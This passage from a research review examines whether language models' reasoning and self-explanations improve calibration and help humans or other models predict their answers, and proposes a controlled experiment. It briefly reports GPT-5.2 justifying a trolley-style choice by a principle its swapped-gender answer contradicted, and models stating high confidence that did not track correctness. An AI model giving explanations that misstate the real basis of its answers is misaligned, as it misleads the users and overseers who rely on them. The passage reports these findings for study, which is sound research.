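Even with these problems, the result suggests that reasoning may improve a model's calibration mainly by writing out alternative answers, which any careful reader could use too. A person who sees the reasoning go back and forth between Cambridge and London has a reason to look up Babbage's birthplace, even without knowing how the model works internally. Yoon and colleagues' edits also support this explanation, since most of the improvement in ECE disappeared when they kept only the supporting steps. If this is right, a developer who shows users only a one-sided summary leaves out the alternatives, which are the most useful part of the reasoning.

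Podolak and Verma's results don't establish their further claim that the model has no hidden estimate of its own certainty. Without any reasoning, the model still had an AUROC of 0.66 on factual questions, which is poor but better than chance. Kumaran and colleagues also found a stored estimate of confidence in Gemma 3 27B when it had written no reasoning.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found that activations in three open models carried information about whether an answer was right, but along a different direction from the one that governed stated confidence. Adjusting the stated confidence to match this internal signal substantially improved calibration. When the models had to reason and state a confidence in the same response, the reasoning disrupted their stated confidence and worsened calibration. A model can therefore have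 internal information about its accuracy without using it in its reasoning or stated confidence.

### Predicting what a model will do next

If a model's explanation draws on private self-knowledge, it should help a reader understand that model better than another model's explanation of the same answer would. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* with 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. For example, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease and explained why. A second model then predicted the first model's answer for a similar patient, with and without the explanation.

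Their score measures how much of the possible improvement an explanation delivers:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

An explanation that raises the accuracy of predictions from 70% to 79% scores 30%, because it closes 9 points of the 30-point gap to perfect accuracy. Explanations helped for all 18 models, with scores from 11.0% to 36.5%. Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table covers the three best models in each family.

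| Model family | Own explanation | Another family's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better in every family, so they seem to contain some private information. But explanations from other models provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. Most of the benefit came from giving the reader a sensible reason for the answer, which another capable model could supply just as well.

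Some explanations suggested the wrong prediction. GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a self-driving car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. In 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong despite having the explanation.

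People may benefit less than models do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions after seeing its answer to a related question. When they also saw GPT-4's explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

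Two models that did the same task gained about 15 and 30 percentage points from the explanations, but they could apparently decline to guess, while people had to answer every time. If a missing guess counted as an error, the models may have gained partly because they guessed more often when given explanations. The predictions of models and people also agreed only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. This is a reason for caution about the results of Podolak and Verma and of Mayne and colleagues, because their readers were all models.

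### Predictable answers and correct answers

Mayne and colleagues also asked their 18 models to rate their confidence in each answer as high, medium or low. The ratings were related to the task of predicting what a model will say, but not to the separate task of judging whether it is right.

| Stated confidence | Gain in prediction from the explanation | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| High | 11.9 points | 57.3% |
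| Medium | 10.2 points | 58.1% |
| Low | 4.5 points | 67.8% |

Explanations helped readers most when the model was confident, but confident answers were no more likely to be right. For all eight commercial models, explanations helped more at high confidence than at medium confidence, while results for the smaller open models were mixed. The accuracy figures combine all the models and several kinds of question, which could hide a model whose confidence did track its accuracy. Models also rated their confidence "low" only about 2% of the time.

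A plausible explanation is that the models' confidence reflected how clearly a rule applied to the case. If a model firmly treats a certain kind of chest pain as a sign of heart disease, it will be confident about a patient who has it. Its explanation will mention the chest pain, so a reader can predict its answer for the next patient. The model can be both confident and predictable even if the rule is medically wrong.

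Lee found something similar in her test with the three handwritten answers. For five of the six models, stated confidence was either higher for wrong matches or unrelated to whether a match was right. A model that was sure that formal writing was a sign of an older writer would have been confident in its wrong matches.

An explanation can therefore show readers the rule a model tends to follow without helping them catch its mistakes. To catch mistakes, they need some way to judge whether the rule is sound.

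### Why results from separate studies cannot be subtracted

A larger gain for the model in one paper than for readers in another doesn't show that explanations help models more than people. In Podolak and Verma's experiment, reasoning raised the model's AUROC on factual questions by 0.18. In Fernandes and colleagues' experiment, summaries of a model's reasoning raised people's AUROC on logic problems by 0.001. But the two experiments used different questions and different explanations. They also measured different judgments, since the people in the logic experiment rated their confidence in their own answers rather than the model's.

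The choice of questions within one test can change the result considerably. GPT-4o mini had an AUROC of 0.85 on the 5,000 trivia questions from which Steyvers and colleagues selected the 336 that people saw. On those 336, which included a larger share of questions that the model was unsure about, its AUROC was 0.78. The readers' AUROC was 0.59, so the discrimination gap was 0.19, but it would be 0.26 if the readers were compared with the model's result on all 5,000 questions.

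Brier scores have the same problem because they depend partly on accuracy. Measures such as the share of wrong answers that people accept use yet another scale, and error verifiability evaluates only the reader.

### The missing experiment

A direct comparison needs the same questions, answers and explanations for the model and its readers. It also needs four measurements: the model's confidence before and after it explains a fixed answer, and the readers' confidence with and without that explanation. If $M_0$ and $M_1$ are the model's AUROC without and with the explanation, and $R_0$ and $R_1$ are the readers', the difference in benefit is

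$$(M_1 - M_0) - (R_1 - R_0)$$

None of these studies reports all four quantities for a model and human readers. Steyvers and colleagues measured $M_0$ and $R_1$. To get the other two, they would need to ask the model again after it explains its answer and add a group of people who see only the answer. Podolak and Verma come closer in one respect, because they measured both the model and its reader at different lengths of reasoning. But their reader was another model, its score was not a probability of being right, and the answers could change as the reasoning grew longer.

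The experimenter would also need to calculate Brier scores, because AUROC does not measure overconfidence. With the answers fixed, these scores can be compared across all four conditions. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) shows that people and models can be scored on the same scale. On a shared set of questions, its human tester had a Brier score of 0.105, close to Claude Opus 4.6's 0.103. But this was only one person, who answered the questions instead of reading a model's explanations.

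The kind of explanation should vary too. Koriat and colleagues' participants benefited from writing a reason against their own answer, and readers benefited from explanations that gave both sides. Prompting the model for reasons for and against its answer might therefore help both the model and its readers, while a one-sided justification might help neither.

If the first model's AUROC rose and people's did not, the explanation might contain information that people missed, or the first model might be using information that the explanation left out. Having a second model read the same explanations would help distinguish these possibilities, since an improvement in its AUROC would favour the first. The experimenter could also average the first model's confidence with its readers' and check whether the average identified errors better than either alone. If it did, the model and its readers would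 each have information that the other lacked.
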